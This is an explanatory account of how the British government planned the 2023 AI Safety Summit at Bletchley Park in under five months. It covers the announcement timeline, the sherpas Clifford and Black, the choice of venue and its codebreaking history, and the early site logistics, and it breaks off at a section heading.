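# How Britain organised the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in under five months

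## What the summit was and the calendar it had to meet

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted it, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), led by Michelle Donelan, paid for it. Twenty-eight countries took part, including Britain and China, along with the European Union, the United Nations and people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June, 147 days before it opened.

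The summit was about frontier AI, the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, singled out the danger that people would use such models to do harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, and the danger that humans would lose control of the systems. The government thought other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses, though the summit eventually included a separate session on social harms. The government set five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of the risks among countries, agree on a way for them to keep working together, tell companies what safety measures governments expected of them, arrange some joint research on testing models, and showcase the good that AI might do.

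The organisers wanted a small meeting. In early October Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed to help prepare it, said about 100 people would attend, split roughly between ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. He cited the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The summit turned out larger than planned. The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, published the day before the opening, has 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven multilateral bodies, which would make 120 people with one delegate from each. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* puts the total over both days at approximately 150.

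### A broad first day and a small second one

Donelan was in charge of the first day. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, she would open a plenary with speakers from the countries most advanced in AI and from the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's team for testing models. Delegates would then split into four roundtables on risks: misuse, sudden jumps in what models can do, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society, including election disruption and inequality. Four more roundtables would cover what AI developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The day would end with a panel on AI in education.

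On the second day, which had its own invitation list, Sunak met a small group of governments and companies while Donelan reconvened the ministers from all the countries. British officials called Sunak's guests "like-minded". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from his session, names the European Union, ten countries including Britain, the main American AI companies and the French firm Mistral. China did not attend that session. A week later Clifford told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that Sunak's session dealt with intrusive security testing, which depends on countries that already cooperate on security, and that Chinese AI companies do not serve customers outside China anyway. He said the organisers had always intended to hold that session without China, whose delegation spent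 the day in Donelan's meeting.

On the first day of the summit, the countries published the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks. On the second, the ministers agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the companies in Sunak's session agreed to let governments test their next models before release. None of this was binding. Clifford told the committee that the declaration was a communiqué that created no formal obligations, and that the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement the next day.

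The split also let ministers handle the long first day, so a president or prime minister needed to find time only for the second. But the organisers had to prepare two guest lists and two sets of texts.

### Why that autumn

Clifford told the committee that AI was in the calm before the storm. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Not even their makers could predict what those models would be able to do, so the government wanted countries to be discussing safety before the models were released.

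This explains the hurry better than the choice of November. Clifford also told the committee that most industry observers expected the new models in the summer of 2024, so a summit that spring would still have come before them. Meeting earlier did leave more time to set up the testing, which is probably the best argument for not waiting.

Other efforts to govern AI were already well under way. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part) ran the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Japan led this work on AI rules, which ended in a voluntary code of conduct for developers two days before the summit opened. The European Union was writing a law, the AI Act. In June, the technology news site DIGIT noted that the European Parliament was due to vote on it a week after Sunak's announcement. In November, negotiators were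 still arguing over how to treat the most powerful general-purpose models. Britain's foreign secretary was to convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July, according to the UK government's 7 June release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN also set up an advisory body on AI shortly before the summit.

The overlap took up staff time as well as attention. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who appeared beside Clifford, told the committee that the same officials and ministers fed into the G7 process and set up the summit. Mian offered this as evidence of good coordination, and it probably was, but it also means that one group was doing both jobs during the same months.

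### What has to be ready before leaders arrive

Most leaders' summits recur. The G7 presidency rotates among its members in a fixed order, so a host knows its year well ahead and inherits a format, a guest list and a group of officials who already deal with one another. Britain had to create most of this from scratch for AI. It needed a date, a site, a guest list and a text, and each depended to some extent on the others.

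Nearly everything else in planning a summit depends on the date. A head of government's calendar fills months ahead with fixed meetings, such as the UN General Assembly in September and the yearly G20 and climate summits, and with parliamentary business and elections at home. The host's staff have to find days that suit several leaders. They would normally consult the most important guests' offices privately before announcing a date, because a public date is awkward to move and a summit loses much of its purpose if those guests cannot attend. Even a well-chosen date does not guarantee attendance, and in October 2023 it was still unclear which leaders would come to Bletchley.

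Hardly any of the work of preparing a summit site can begin until the venue is chosen, and security makes that work slow. Police have to search the grounds and control who enters, and visiting leaders' protection teams want to inspect the site themselves. The host also needs meeting rooms, interpreters' booths, secure communications and space for the press, and few venues have all of these ready. Bletchley Park (2023) reported that contractors had put up temporary structures at the site for the attendees, and that the Victorian mansion had needed maintenance and conservation work.

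Each invitation to a summit is a diplomatic decision. Inviting one country raises the question of why its neighbour is missing, and governments like to know who else is coming, and at what rank, before they reply. Whether to invite China was one such decision. After a government accepts, its delegates still need to be registered and given passes, and they often need visas. When the UK government announced the venue on 24 August, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit*, it could not yet provide a list of attendees or arrangements for journalists, and promised both "in due course".

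Agreeing on the text of the joint statement usually takes longest. Officials draft it before the leaders and ministers meet, under a senior official whom diplomats call a sherpa. The host's sherpa sends a draft to the other governments, each government has its ministries and lawyers review it, and their comments often contradict one another. The host then redrafts the text and sends it out again. With 28 countries and the European Union, a single round can easily take a week or two, and the last few disputed phrases may need several more rounds.

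The countries must have negotiated the Bletchley Declaration before the summit, because they published it on the first day and that day's programme had no session for negotiating a text. Clifford would not describe the talks in detail, but he told the committee that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious at the start, and that open-source models, which developers release for anyone to use and alter, came up in the communiqué as well as the roundtables. Contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce was weekly at first and then daily.

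Two choices made the job quicker. The declaration was not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. The drafters also kept it general, which Clifford attributed to wanting China to sign alongside the United States. They probably could not have finished a more demanding text in the time they had.

Britain's sherpas were Clifford and Jonathan Black, with the title of Prime Minister's Representatives. Black had been British sherpa for both the G7 and the G20, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. He was at Oxford, on leave from the civil service. Clifford ran an investment company, and the government presented his private-sector background as unusual for such a post. He told the committee that both of them had been "hauled in from outside".

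### The dates

The table lists the main dates on which the government made its plans public, with the number of days left before the summit opened on 1 November.

| Date in 2023 | Days left | What the government made public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 147 | The summit itself, for "this autumn" |
| 10 August | 83 | The names of the Prime Minister's Representatives |
| 24 August | 69 | The venue and the date |
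| 4 September | 58 | The five objectives, and the start of formal talks with countries and companies |
| 16 October | 16 | The programme |
| 31 October | 1 | The list of attending governments and organisations |

These are publication dates, and some of the decisions were certainly made earlier. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), dated 10 August, already placed the summit in November, two weeks before the government confirmed it, and reported that many people doubted it would happen on time.

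When the government named a date and a place on 24 August, 78 of the 147 days had gone. It said Clifford and Black would rally other countries "over the next three months", although the summit was due to open in under ten weeks. Formal talks began in the first week of September, when about 60 per cent of the lead time had passed. This fits with Clifford telling the committee on 8 November that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, which would be around the end of August. He also mentioned working with the Chinese government during the summer preparations, so some work must have been done in the earlier weeks. But the main diplomatic effort, including most of the work on a text for 28 countries, seems to have taken place in about nine weeks.

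The last dates in the table are just as tight. Guests had 16 days' public notice of the topics, though governments may well have seen drafts. On the eve of the meeting, the attendee list still wrongly included New Zealand and left out Chile. The UK government's 2023 text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* lists Chile among the countries represented but not New Zealand, which joined the declaration only in October 2024. A late change of guests is the most likely explanation, though a clerical error would produce the same mismatch.

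The first gap in the table is the longest. On 7 June the UK government gave a season for the summit but no date or place. When it named its two representatives 64 days later, it was still promising to confirm the final dates "shortly".

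## June to August 2023: a summit announced without a date, place or guest list

Sunak announced the summit while in Washington to meet President Joe Biden. The UK government promised that "this autumn" Britain would host "the first major global summit on AI safety". It said the guests would be key countries, leading technology companies and researchers, but it didn't name any country or say whether it expected national leaders or their ministers. Reuters pointed out that there was no date, in a story Inquirer Technology ran as *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

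The summit's purpose was also unclear. In the summary at the top of its release, the government wrote that guests would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks, but further down it wrote only that they would consider the risks and discuss how to reduce them together. The difference affected preparations, because governments have to negotiate a text beforehand if they mean to agree on measures, while a discussion mainly needs an agenda. On 10 August, lawyers at Akin Gump still listed the concrete result Britain wanted as an open question, and the government did not publish its objectives until September.

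The plan already had some support in June. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the government's release included praise from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a Microsoft executive. The release had no statement from a foreign government, but in the Atlantic Declaration, the joint statement from Sunak's visit, the United States committed itself to attend "at a high level", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer that September from the technology minister, Paul Scully (2023). That did not settle who would represent it. The other G7 members had committed themselves to less. The British government described them as united, at their Hiroshima summit in May, in wanting a shared approach to AI, but this was not an agreement to attend a meeting in Britain.

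The Washington visit probably explains why Sunak announced the summit before it had a date, place or guest list. Dozens of experts had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity. Clifford later said in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford* that Sunak thought time was limited and Britain was small and nimble enough to act in time. In Washington, Sunak could ask for American support in person, a chance he would have missed if he had waited for officials to agree on a date with the main guests.

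### Questions in Parliament

Members of both houses tried to learn more in June and July, without much success. A peer asked how the government would ensure places at the summit for civil society, academics and people harmed by algorithms. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, opened his reply on 21 June with the same list of key countries, companies and researchers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In July an MP asked what consultation DSIT had held with civil society about the summit, and Scully began his answer with nearly the same sentence. The government seems to have added civil society to its description of the guests only on 4 September.

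Another MP asked how many officials were working on the summit and when DSIT would publish a draft agenda. The department gave neither a number nor a date in its answer, which is on the website Parallel Parliament. It said that teams in DSIT and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) were preparing the summit with Britain's diplomats abroad, and that "work continues on the exact scope and outcomes". The department still wrote of "this autumn", so the answer probably dates from before the government named the days in November. It suggests that ministers did not yet have a finished agenda.

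### What foreign officials heard in August

By mid-August foreign officials were complaining to the press. Politico reported that officials from four countries had urged Britain to hurry, according to City AM's *Sunak's global AI safety summit plans 'vague' despite provisional autumn date*. An embassy official told Politico that Britain had passed on little information although "we're getting quite close to the date now", and called the provisional date of early November "pretty vague". A senior European diplomat wanted Britain to "step up its summit planning" so that the meeting could achieve something of substance. Electronic Specifier's *UK Government urged to step up AI safety summit plans* attributed the "pretty vague" remark to other nations, but City AM's fuller account attributed it only to the embassy official.

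All of these people were anonymous, and diplomats nearly always want more notice than they get, but their complaint was specific. An embassy told only "early November" can warn its capital that a summit is coming, but it cannot ask a minister to keep two days free. The European diplomat's worry was probably more serious, since less than three months remained to negotiate anything of substance and nobody had sent round a draft agenda.

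Politico also found that some people in the British government expected the summit in early November and others in December, according to *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?*, the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily's summary of the British and American reporting. Either nobody had decided the date or few people knew it. The second seems somewhat more likely, because embassies had already heard "early November" and Akin Gump was writing about November on 10 August. But if the date had been firm, Britain could easily have told friendly embassies in confidence. The organisers probably had a preferred week and were not yet sure they could keep it.

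Bloomberg's reporters, meanwhile, had learned a good deal of the plan. On 15 August they reported that Britain would probably invite Biden and the other G7 leaders, along with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *UK AI summit plans progress, event now expected in the fall* (2023). They had Bletchley Park as the intended venue, and they knew that officials were still arguing over whether to invite China. They also had some ideas for the agenda:

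- a threshold of computing power above which governments would regulate AI chips
- watermarks on content that AI systems generate
- ways to monitor who buys the most powerful chips.

None of the roundtables in the October programme was about chips or watermarks. Officials may have dropped these ideas in the autumn, or may only have been trying them out.

### The appointment of Clifford and Black

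Donelan's department named Clifford and Black as Britain's negotiators on 10 August, in the press release *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Their job was to rally the leading AI nations, companies and experts, and steer them towards a shared approach to the risks. The government also promised in the release that "country leaders" would take part, which it had not said in June.

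Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) loosely described Black as a former senior diplomat, though he was a civil servant on leave who had spent most of his career in London. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, he worked at the centre of British government for two decades and had been a sherpa, a senior Brexit negotiator and Deputy National Security Adviser. He knew how governments agree on a text. His security background probably helped too, since Britain wanted governments to test AI models for national security risks.

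Clifford co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First in 2011, and the year before his appointment it raised £130 million to invest in new technology founders, according to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023). He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, and the government said he would keep that post separate from his summit work. According to a profile in TIME, he had helped design the government's AI taskforce in the spring of 2023 and was on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies. He told the magazine that governments have protocols for communicating with one another, but that until 2023 they had none for OpenAI and Anthropic. His relationships with the companies are the best argument for appointing an investor, because a career diplomat would have had to build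 them in the few weeks available.

Black and Clifford seem to have shared the work with governments, with Clifford adding his knowledge of the companies and Black his experience of how such negotiations run. The government did not describe a split between countries and companies when it appointed them, and their later work does not fit one. Both went to Beijing in September to seek support, as James Titcomb reported in the Telegraph, and Clifford told ChinaTalk that the team met officials, companies and academics in China. He also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and TIME credits him with leading the negotiations at the summit. Most of the detail comes from Clifford's own interviews and evidence, though, so Black's share was probably larger than it looks.

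Clifford told ChinaTalk that he knew the AI industry reasonably well, but that AI was a small part of what Britain discusses with any country or large company. He had arrived asking what Britain wanted on AI and what it could trade for it. Some of the technology companies he needed were then unhappy with Britain's online safety bill, which was unrelated to the summit but affected how they dealt with the government. He said he would have liked a crash course in how people make decisions inside and outside the British system. With a longer lead time, he could have learned this before the negotiations started.

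### Who was in charge

Akin Gump's lawyers had another open question on 10 August, which was who within the British government was running the event. It was a fair thing to ask, because several people had a claim:

- Sunak had announced the summit, and Clifford and Black were his representatives. His AI adviser in Downing Street, Henry de Zoete, led the government's AI strategy, including the summit, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*.
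- Donelan's department announced the two appointments and was responsible for AI policy. DSIT was itself only four months old when Sunak announced the summit.
- The FCDO ran the embassies that would have to persuade other governments to come. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, welcomed the appointments alongside Donelan without either of them saying whose department was leading.
- Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, had chaired the government's AI taskforce since June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave it £100 million and delegated authority. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its researchers prepared the demonstrations that opened the summit's roundtables.

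In practice, DSIT seems to have handled the daily work. Clifford told the committee he had landed in "the Department", and his fellow witness Emran Mian credited its officials and ministers with setting up the summit. The government also named DSIT as the lead on AI policy in a statement of 19 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Larger decisions, such as inviting China or asking another leader to come, would have needed Downing Street as well. An embassy trying to get a firm date in early August could easily have asked the wrong office, or asked the right one and found that it was waiting for another.

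DSIT did not give the size of the team when the MP asked for it. The nearest figure comes from February 2024, when the minister Saqib Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP that the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute had roughly 200 officials between them. That total covers regulation, risk and other work unrelated to the summit, and the institute had been hiring for months by then. The summit team inside DSIT in August 2023 was almost certainly much smaller, not counting FCDO staff and embassies.

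Its members came largely from the department's existing AI policy staff. Clifford told the committee, "with a tiny bit of bias", that ten weeks of negotiating had probably made them the best-qualified civil servants in the world on international AI questions. This suggests they were learning the work as they did it. Mian said the department still needed to build up its international expertise after the summit.

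### "Already in full flow"

The government answered the complaints in August through a spokesperson quoted by City AM. The spokesperson said that Britain would host the summit that autumn, that Clifford and Black would lead the talks, and that preparations and discussions with international partners were "already in full flow". The government repeated the phrase on 24 August when it announced the date and venue, as Asian Lite's *UK to host summit focusing on safe AI development* reported.

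On the day of the first reply, the public knew the season of the summit, its general purpose and the names of two representatives whom the government had appointed only days before. That proves little by itself, because officials can do much of their work without publishing it. The government's announcement on 4 September is better evidence. It marked "the start of formal engagement" and said that Black and Clifford would "begin discussions with countries", which is hard to reconcile with discussions being in full flow in mid-August.

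The word "formal" means that part of the claim could still be true. Britain had American support from June, and Clifford mentioned dealing with the Chinese government during the summer. He was also giving interviews about the summit in August. But he told ChinaTalk that he had worked on it for only ten weeks, plus a handover afterwards, which would mean he started around 23 August. His evidence to MPs suggests the end of that month. Both dates are approximate, but on either one, Clifford, who was one of the two people due to lead the talks, had not properly started when the spokesperson said they were in full flow. The spokesperson was probably right about the preparations but exaggerated the discussions with international partners, who included the officials complaining to Politico.

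Some of the information foreign governments lacked in August already existed. The venue is the clearest example, since Bloomberg reported it nine days before the government announced it. The date was probably close to settled too, because the government's announcement, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, confirmed both. If so, Britain could have avoided much of the complaint about vagueness by telling embassies a week or two earlier.

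The organisers could not have announced the agenda or the guest list any earlier, because they had not finished either. They settled the guest list last. On 22 September, almost a month after Britain announced the date, Coulter (2023) reported in *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says* that Britain was still keeping the guest list secret and that some companies would not say whether they had been invited. Britain had invited Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president, but a spokesperson said the EU was still deciding whether to take part.

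## August 2023: why Bletchley Park was chosen

On 24 August the government confirmed Bletchley Park as the venue, calling it "one of the birthplaces of computer science". An unnamed official told Reuters that delegates would probably discuss election misinformation and the use of AI in war, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain will host AI summit at WW2 code breaking centre* (2023). The October programme had no roundtable on war.

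Every reason ministers gave for the venue was historical. In the UK government's announcement, Sunak said there was "no better place" for the summit because Britain had long been home to transformative technologies. Donelan said the backdrop would "reaffirm our historic leadership" in overseeing new technology, and Cleverly said that "the origins of modern AI can be traced back to Bletchley Park." None of the three mentioned meeting rooms, transport or security. On the summit's last day, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that nowhere could be more fitting than the place where Turing cracked Enigma and codebreakers used "the world's first electronic computer". The Associated Press reported that Britain had chosen the site for its symbolism.

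Bletchley's symbolism was politically useful because it would remind visitors that Britain had once been ahead in computing. Most of the leading AI companies were American, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on making their products safe.

### The claim about the origins of AI

Cleverly's claim is easier to defend for the people who worked at Bletchley than for the machines they used.

The most famous target was Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher their radio messages. Building on earlier Polish work, the mathematician Alan Turing designed the bombe, an electromechanical device for finding Enigma settings. The codebreakers guessed part of a message, and the bombe tested settings in turn, rejecting those that contradicted the guess. Thomas Cheetham, the museum's research officer, described Enigma-breaking in Blooloop's *Bringing WWII codebreaking to life at Bletchley Park* as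 ruling out the wrong answers. LBC's *‘No better place’ than Bletchley Park* (2023) called the bombes "early forms of computer intelligence", which is misleading. A bombe did one kind of search very fast, but it could not learn, and people had to supply the guess and check the result.

Colossus was much closer to a computer. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built it to attack the Lorenz cipher, which Hitler used to communicate with his generals. It read an intercepted message from paper tape and counted patterns that pointed to the settings of the Lorenz machine. Ten Colossus machines were in use by the end of the war. Sunak called Colossus the first electronic computer, AP called it the first programmable digital one, and the Bletchley Park museum called it "semi-programmable". The museum's term is probably the fairest, since operators could change what Colossus did with switches and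 plugs but could not store a program in it. Turing did not design Colossus. The first Colossus began work at Bletchley in early 1944, and Iain Standen, the museum's chief executive, told Blooloop that Turing no longer worked there from 1943 onwards.

Neither machine was an AI system, but several of the people around them later helped found the field. At Bletchley, Turing talked with two younger colleagues, Jack Good and Donald Michie, about machines that might play chess and learn from experience. In 1950 he proposed the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. Michie later built a device that learned noughts and crosses, and he set up an AI research group in Edinburgh. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and that people would need to keep the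 first one under control. One of the summit's roundtables covered nearly the same subject 58 years later. The government named Good and Michie in its announcement, but only as codebreakers who had written a lot about AI.

Statistics also links Bletchley to AI. Turing worked out a way to add up many small pieces of evidence for or against a guess about Enigma, and Good developed the idea after the war. Much of machine learning relies on the same kind of reasoning, though it also draws on many other ideas.

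The machines themselves probably had little influence on AI, because the codebreakers could not talk about their work and it became widely known only in the 1970s. The American researchers who named artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s had read Turing's published papers, but they almost certainly knew nothing about Colossus. Any influence Bletchley had on them came through its veterans' later publications.

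The word "modern" is a bigger problem. The summit was about systems that learn from enormous amounts of data, and Clifford dated their rise to around 2012. When he opened a later event with a history of the field, he said that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had lacked the computing power, according to the National Science and Media Museum's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*. Things changed with new chips from Nvidia and the work of a team in Canada under the British-born scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Cleverly's claim would have been easier to defend if it had been about the origins of computing, or of the idea of AI. But his version spread, and Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023) repeated it as fact without attributing it to him.

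Historians complain that the popular story of Bletchley leaves out most of its staff. Chris Smith of Coventry University told AP that people imagine a few eccentric scientists winning the war with bits of wire. Almost 10,000 people worked there, three-quarters of them women. Smith compared it to a factory and "a massive civil service bureaucracy". He thought it impossible to prove how much their work shortened the war, but had no doubt that it sped up the development of computing.

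Smith's account arguably suited the summit better than the ministers' did. Sunak wanted governments to test AI models themselves, which requires the state to employ many skilled people. Bletchley's wartime organisation, the Government Code and Cypher School, became GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Emran Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. The site also had a history with the United States, whose support the summit needed most. Four American codebreakers visited in February 1941, before their country had entered the war, and the two sides began to share secrets. Ministers mentioned none of this in the announcement on 24 August. Turing is much better known, and an announcement to the world's press was probably not the place to explain the history of the civil service.

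### The practical case

Bletchley Park belongs to an independent charity, the Bletchley Park Trust, which has been restoring the 25-acre site since 1992 and runs it as a museum. It lies about 45 miles north-west of London. SiliconANGLE noted that it is also between Oxford and Cambridge, whose universities do much of Britain's AI research.

Bletchley Park, a museum in its own grounds, suited organisers with little time. They could close it to the public and control who came in, which is much harder in a hotel or on a city street. They had few parties to negotiate with, although The National Museum of Computing, a separate museum on the same site, also had to close (*Museum Closed*, 2023). Bletchley was near enough to London for ministers to travel there in the morning.

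The site was also in better condition than it had been for years. The Bletchley Park Trust was finishing a £13 million restoration of three wartime buildings, according to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2023*. It opened a learning centre with eight teaching spaces in June and a 250-seat auditorium in September. On paper, this was close to what the summit's first day required, which was one hall for everybody and several rooms for smaller groups. But the auditorium can't have been much of a selling point on a visit that summer, because it had not yet opened when Bloomberg reported the venue in mid-August.

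The Trust had good financial reasons to agree. It is an independent museum and depends heavily on ticket sales. Excluding school groups, it had 197,881 visitors in 2023, compared with nearly 300,000 a year before the pandemic. The trustees listed financial resilience as one of their two main risks. The organisers paid for some repairs and a hire fee that covered the income lost during nine days of closure. DSIT later agreed to fund an exhibition about AI. The time of year also helped, because the Trust normally relies on its summer savings to get through the winter.

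Standen, who had run the museum since 2012, also called the summit "a huge opportunity to showcase our museum" to leaders and the international press. He told Blooloop afterwards that people could now see why they should come to Bletchley to ask questions about technology.

### Who proposed it

No account of how the government chose Bletchley Park has come to light, nor has the name of any other venue it considered. It is also unknown when officials first approached the Trust, but it must have been before 24 August, when Standen welcomed the decision in the government's press release, and was most likely before Bloomberg's report of 15 August.

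The government probably approached the Trust first. Standen said the Trust was privileged "to have been chosen", and he wrote in the annual report that the government wanted to hold the summit there. Sir David Brown, who chairs the Trust, listed the summit among the opportunities that had "presented themselves" that year. If the Trust had lobbied for the summit, they would probably have described it differently, though a charity might play down its lobbying out of tact.

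Clifford probably didn't suggest Bletchley Park, since he started work only after the press had named the venue. That leaves Downing Street and DSIT, which must both at least have agreed to it. Milton Keynes City Council also seems to have known in advance. On the day of the announcement, it told residents in *Milton Keynes welcomes global AI Safety Summit* that it was working with Thames Valley Police and would provisionally publish guidance on 21 September.

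Officials may have considered other venues, although no rival to Bletchley Park is known. Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London where ministers often hold diplomatic conferences, was an obvious alternative and would probably have needed much less building work. Sunak interviewed Elon Musk there on the evening of 2 November, after the summit had closed.

### Whether the venue set the size of the meeting

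Clifford gave two reasons for the limit of about 100 people, the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had already given the second reason, stating that a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 participants was necessary to achieve the summit's objectives, but it did not mention the site's capacity. The government first published the introduction on 25 September, and the list of later changes does not mention the number of participants, so the limit was almost certainly in the original version.

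This does not prove that officials set the number before choosing the venue. They had probably picked the site more than a month earlier, and they could have worked out how many people would fit and then found a better-sounding reason for the number.

The site itself is stronger evidence, because it eventually held half as many people again as Clifford had announced. A month before the summit, more than 3,000 people visited Bletchley Park over two days for its 1940s Weekend. Ministers need far more room than museum visitors because they bring advisers, interpreters and bodyguards, and broadcasters from several countries were also working on the site. But the organisers could add space. Contractors put up more than ten temporary structures, according to *Scaling the summit*, an account from FCDO Services, the foreign ministry's services arm.

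The format probably limited attendance more than the grounds did. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the first day, put the size of each roundtable at 35 delegates (*Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Four roundtables ran at a time, giving 140 places, and 35 people is already a lot for a conversation. To double the attendance, the organisers would have needed twice as many tables or tables of 70, even in a London conference centre.

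So Bletchley Park suited the small summit that the government wanted anyway. It was too small for an event on the scale of the yearly UN climate conferences, which Clifford gave as an example of what the summit would not be, or for hosting the wider debate on the same site. The government instead held four official events elsewhere during October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. It could have run these alongside the main meeting in a large conference centre and let their participants mix with the ministers.

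The venue also made it easier for Clifford to turn away the many start-ups and investors who, UKTN reported, wanted to come, because he could cite a lack of room instead of telling them they were not important enough. He was open about the other reason, writing that the companies invited should be "those building the most powerful models", according to Tech Monitor, which also found critics who thought the limit was a mistake. Still, some people took the point about space literally. TelecomTV's *UK's AI ambitions look a tad artificial* said the summit would "have space for just 100 delegates".

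### The journey and the name

The best-known complaint about the location came from Margetts, who wrote that it "made for a difficult day for people without helicopters". She works in Oxford and London, so she had a shorter journey than nearly anyone from abroad. Bletchley is between Oxford and Cambridge, but it was apparently not easy to reach from Oxford. Delegates staying in London had to make a return trip of about 90 miles on each of the two days and go through security checks. Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?* placed the mansion on "London's leafy outskirts", though it is about 45 miles from the city.

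Margetts made the remark in passing. She had expected little from the summit because of its narrow focus on extreme risks, but she left thinking the day had been important. Seeing senior representatives of the United States and China on the same stage "felt like a moment". She also valued the private conversations that were possible with so many senior people in one place. The remote site may have encouraged these conversations, since delegates could not easily leave for other meetings between sessions.

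TelecomTV described the venue as an English country house with some "very undistinguished-looking wooden huts". It also suspected that the summit's ambitions had shrunk as the publicity grew. That suspicion was fair, because the government had justified its choice of venue entirely by the site's history.

A more serious objection is that the setting favoured one view of AI. Bletchley Park stands for secret work against a wartime enemy, which fits a meeting about cyberattacks and biological weapons much better than one about biased hiring software. Physics World presented the summit as the second time the mansion had been the centre of a global effort to use technology for security. But the government had its own reasons for concentrating on those dangers and would have done so in any building. The wartime associations don't seem to have put off foreign governments, since Germany, Italy and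 Japan, whose messages the codebreakers had read, all took part.

The Trust counted nearly 200 print articles and more than 5,500 web articles that mentioned Bletchley Park during the summit, along with over 4,000 mentions on radio and television. BBC Radio 4 broadcast its main morning news programme live from Turing's old office. These figures are good evidence that the museum benefited, but weaker evidence that the venue helped the summit, because reporters would have followed Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk to any site in Britain. The site's history did give reporters something to film and explain while the delegates talked in private.

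The more lasting benefit was the name. Governments often name a declaration after the place where they agree on it, and "Bletchley" was short, distinctive and already associated with computers. A text agreed at Lancaster House would probably have become another London Declaration, a name NATO and the Commonwealth had already used. Within weeks people were using "Bletchley" to mean the summit as well as the place. Clifford told ChinaTalk that "Bletchley was trying to do two distinct things". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made fun of the "grandly named Bletchley Declaration" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, though he thought the meeting had moved the world forward. The name was still in use after later summits. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam complained that these had become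 showcases for companies, and contrasted them with the serious effort that "began at Bletchley Park".

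## September to November 2023: building and securing the site

The museum at Bletchley Park stayed open to visitors until Friday 27 October 2023. While it was open, the organisers had to prepare the site for ministers, company heads and at least a few national leaders. They needed meeting rooms, space for broadcasters and a police cordon around the site.

The FCDO gave much of this job to Identity, an events company it regularly used. According to *AI Safety Summit*, an account on Identity's website, the company's work covered construction, branding, delegate management, production and digital content. Hiring one company for all of this probably saved time, because fewer firms had to wait for one another.

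Identity wrote that it had "only six weeks' notice", which puts its start at about 20 September, counting back from 1 November. By then 105 of the 147 days had gone, and the government had announced the venue almost four weeks earlier. The delay was probably because the organisers didn't yet know what they needed. An events company can't order much until it knows roughly how many people are coming and how many rooms they will use, and the government first published its figure of around 100 participants on 25 September. The search for a contractor can't explain much of the delay, since Identity was already the FCDO's preferred agency for major events. Identity may also have heard about the job informally before the go-ahead, but it would have had little reason to say so when it was advertising its speed.

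### Four structures or more than ten

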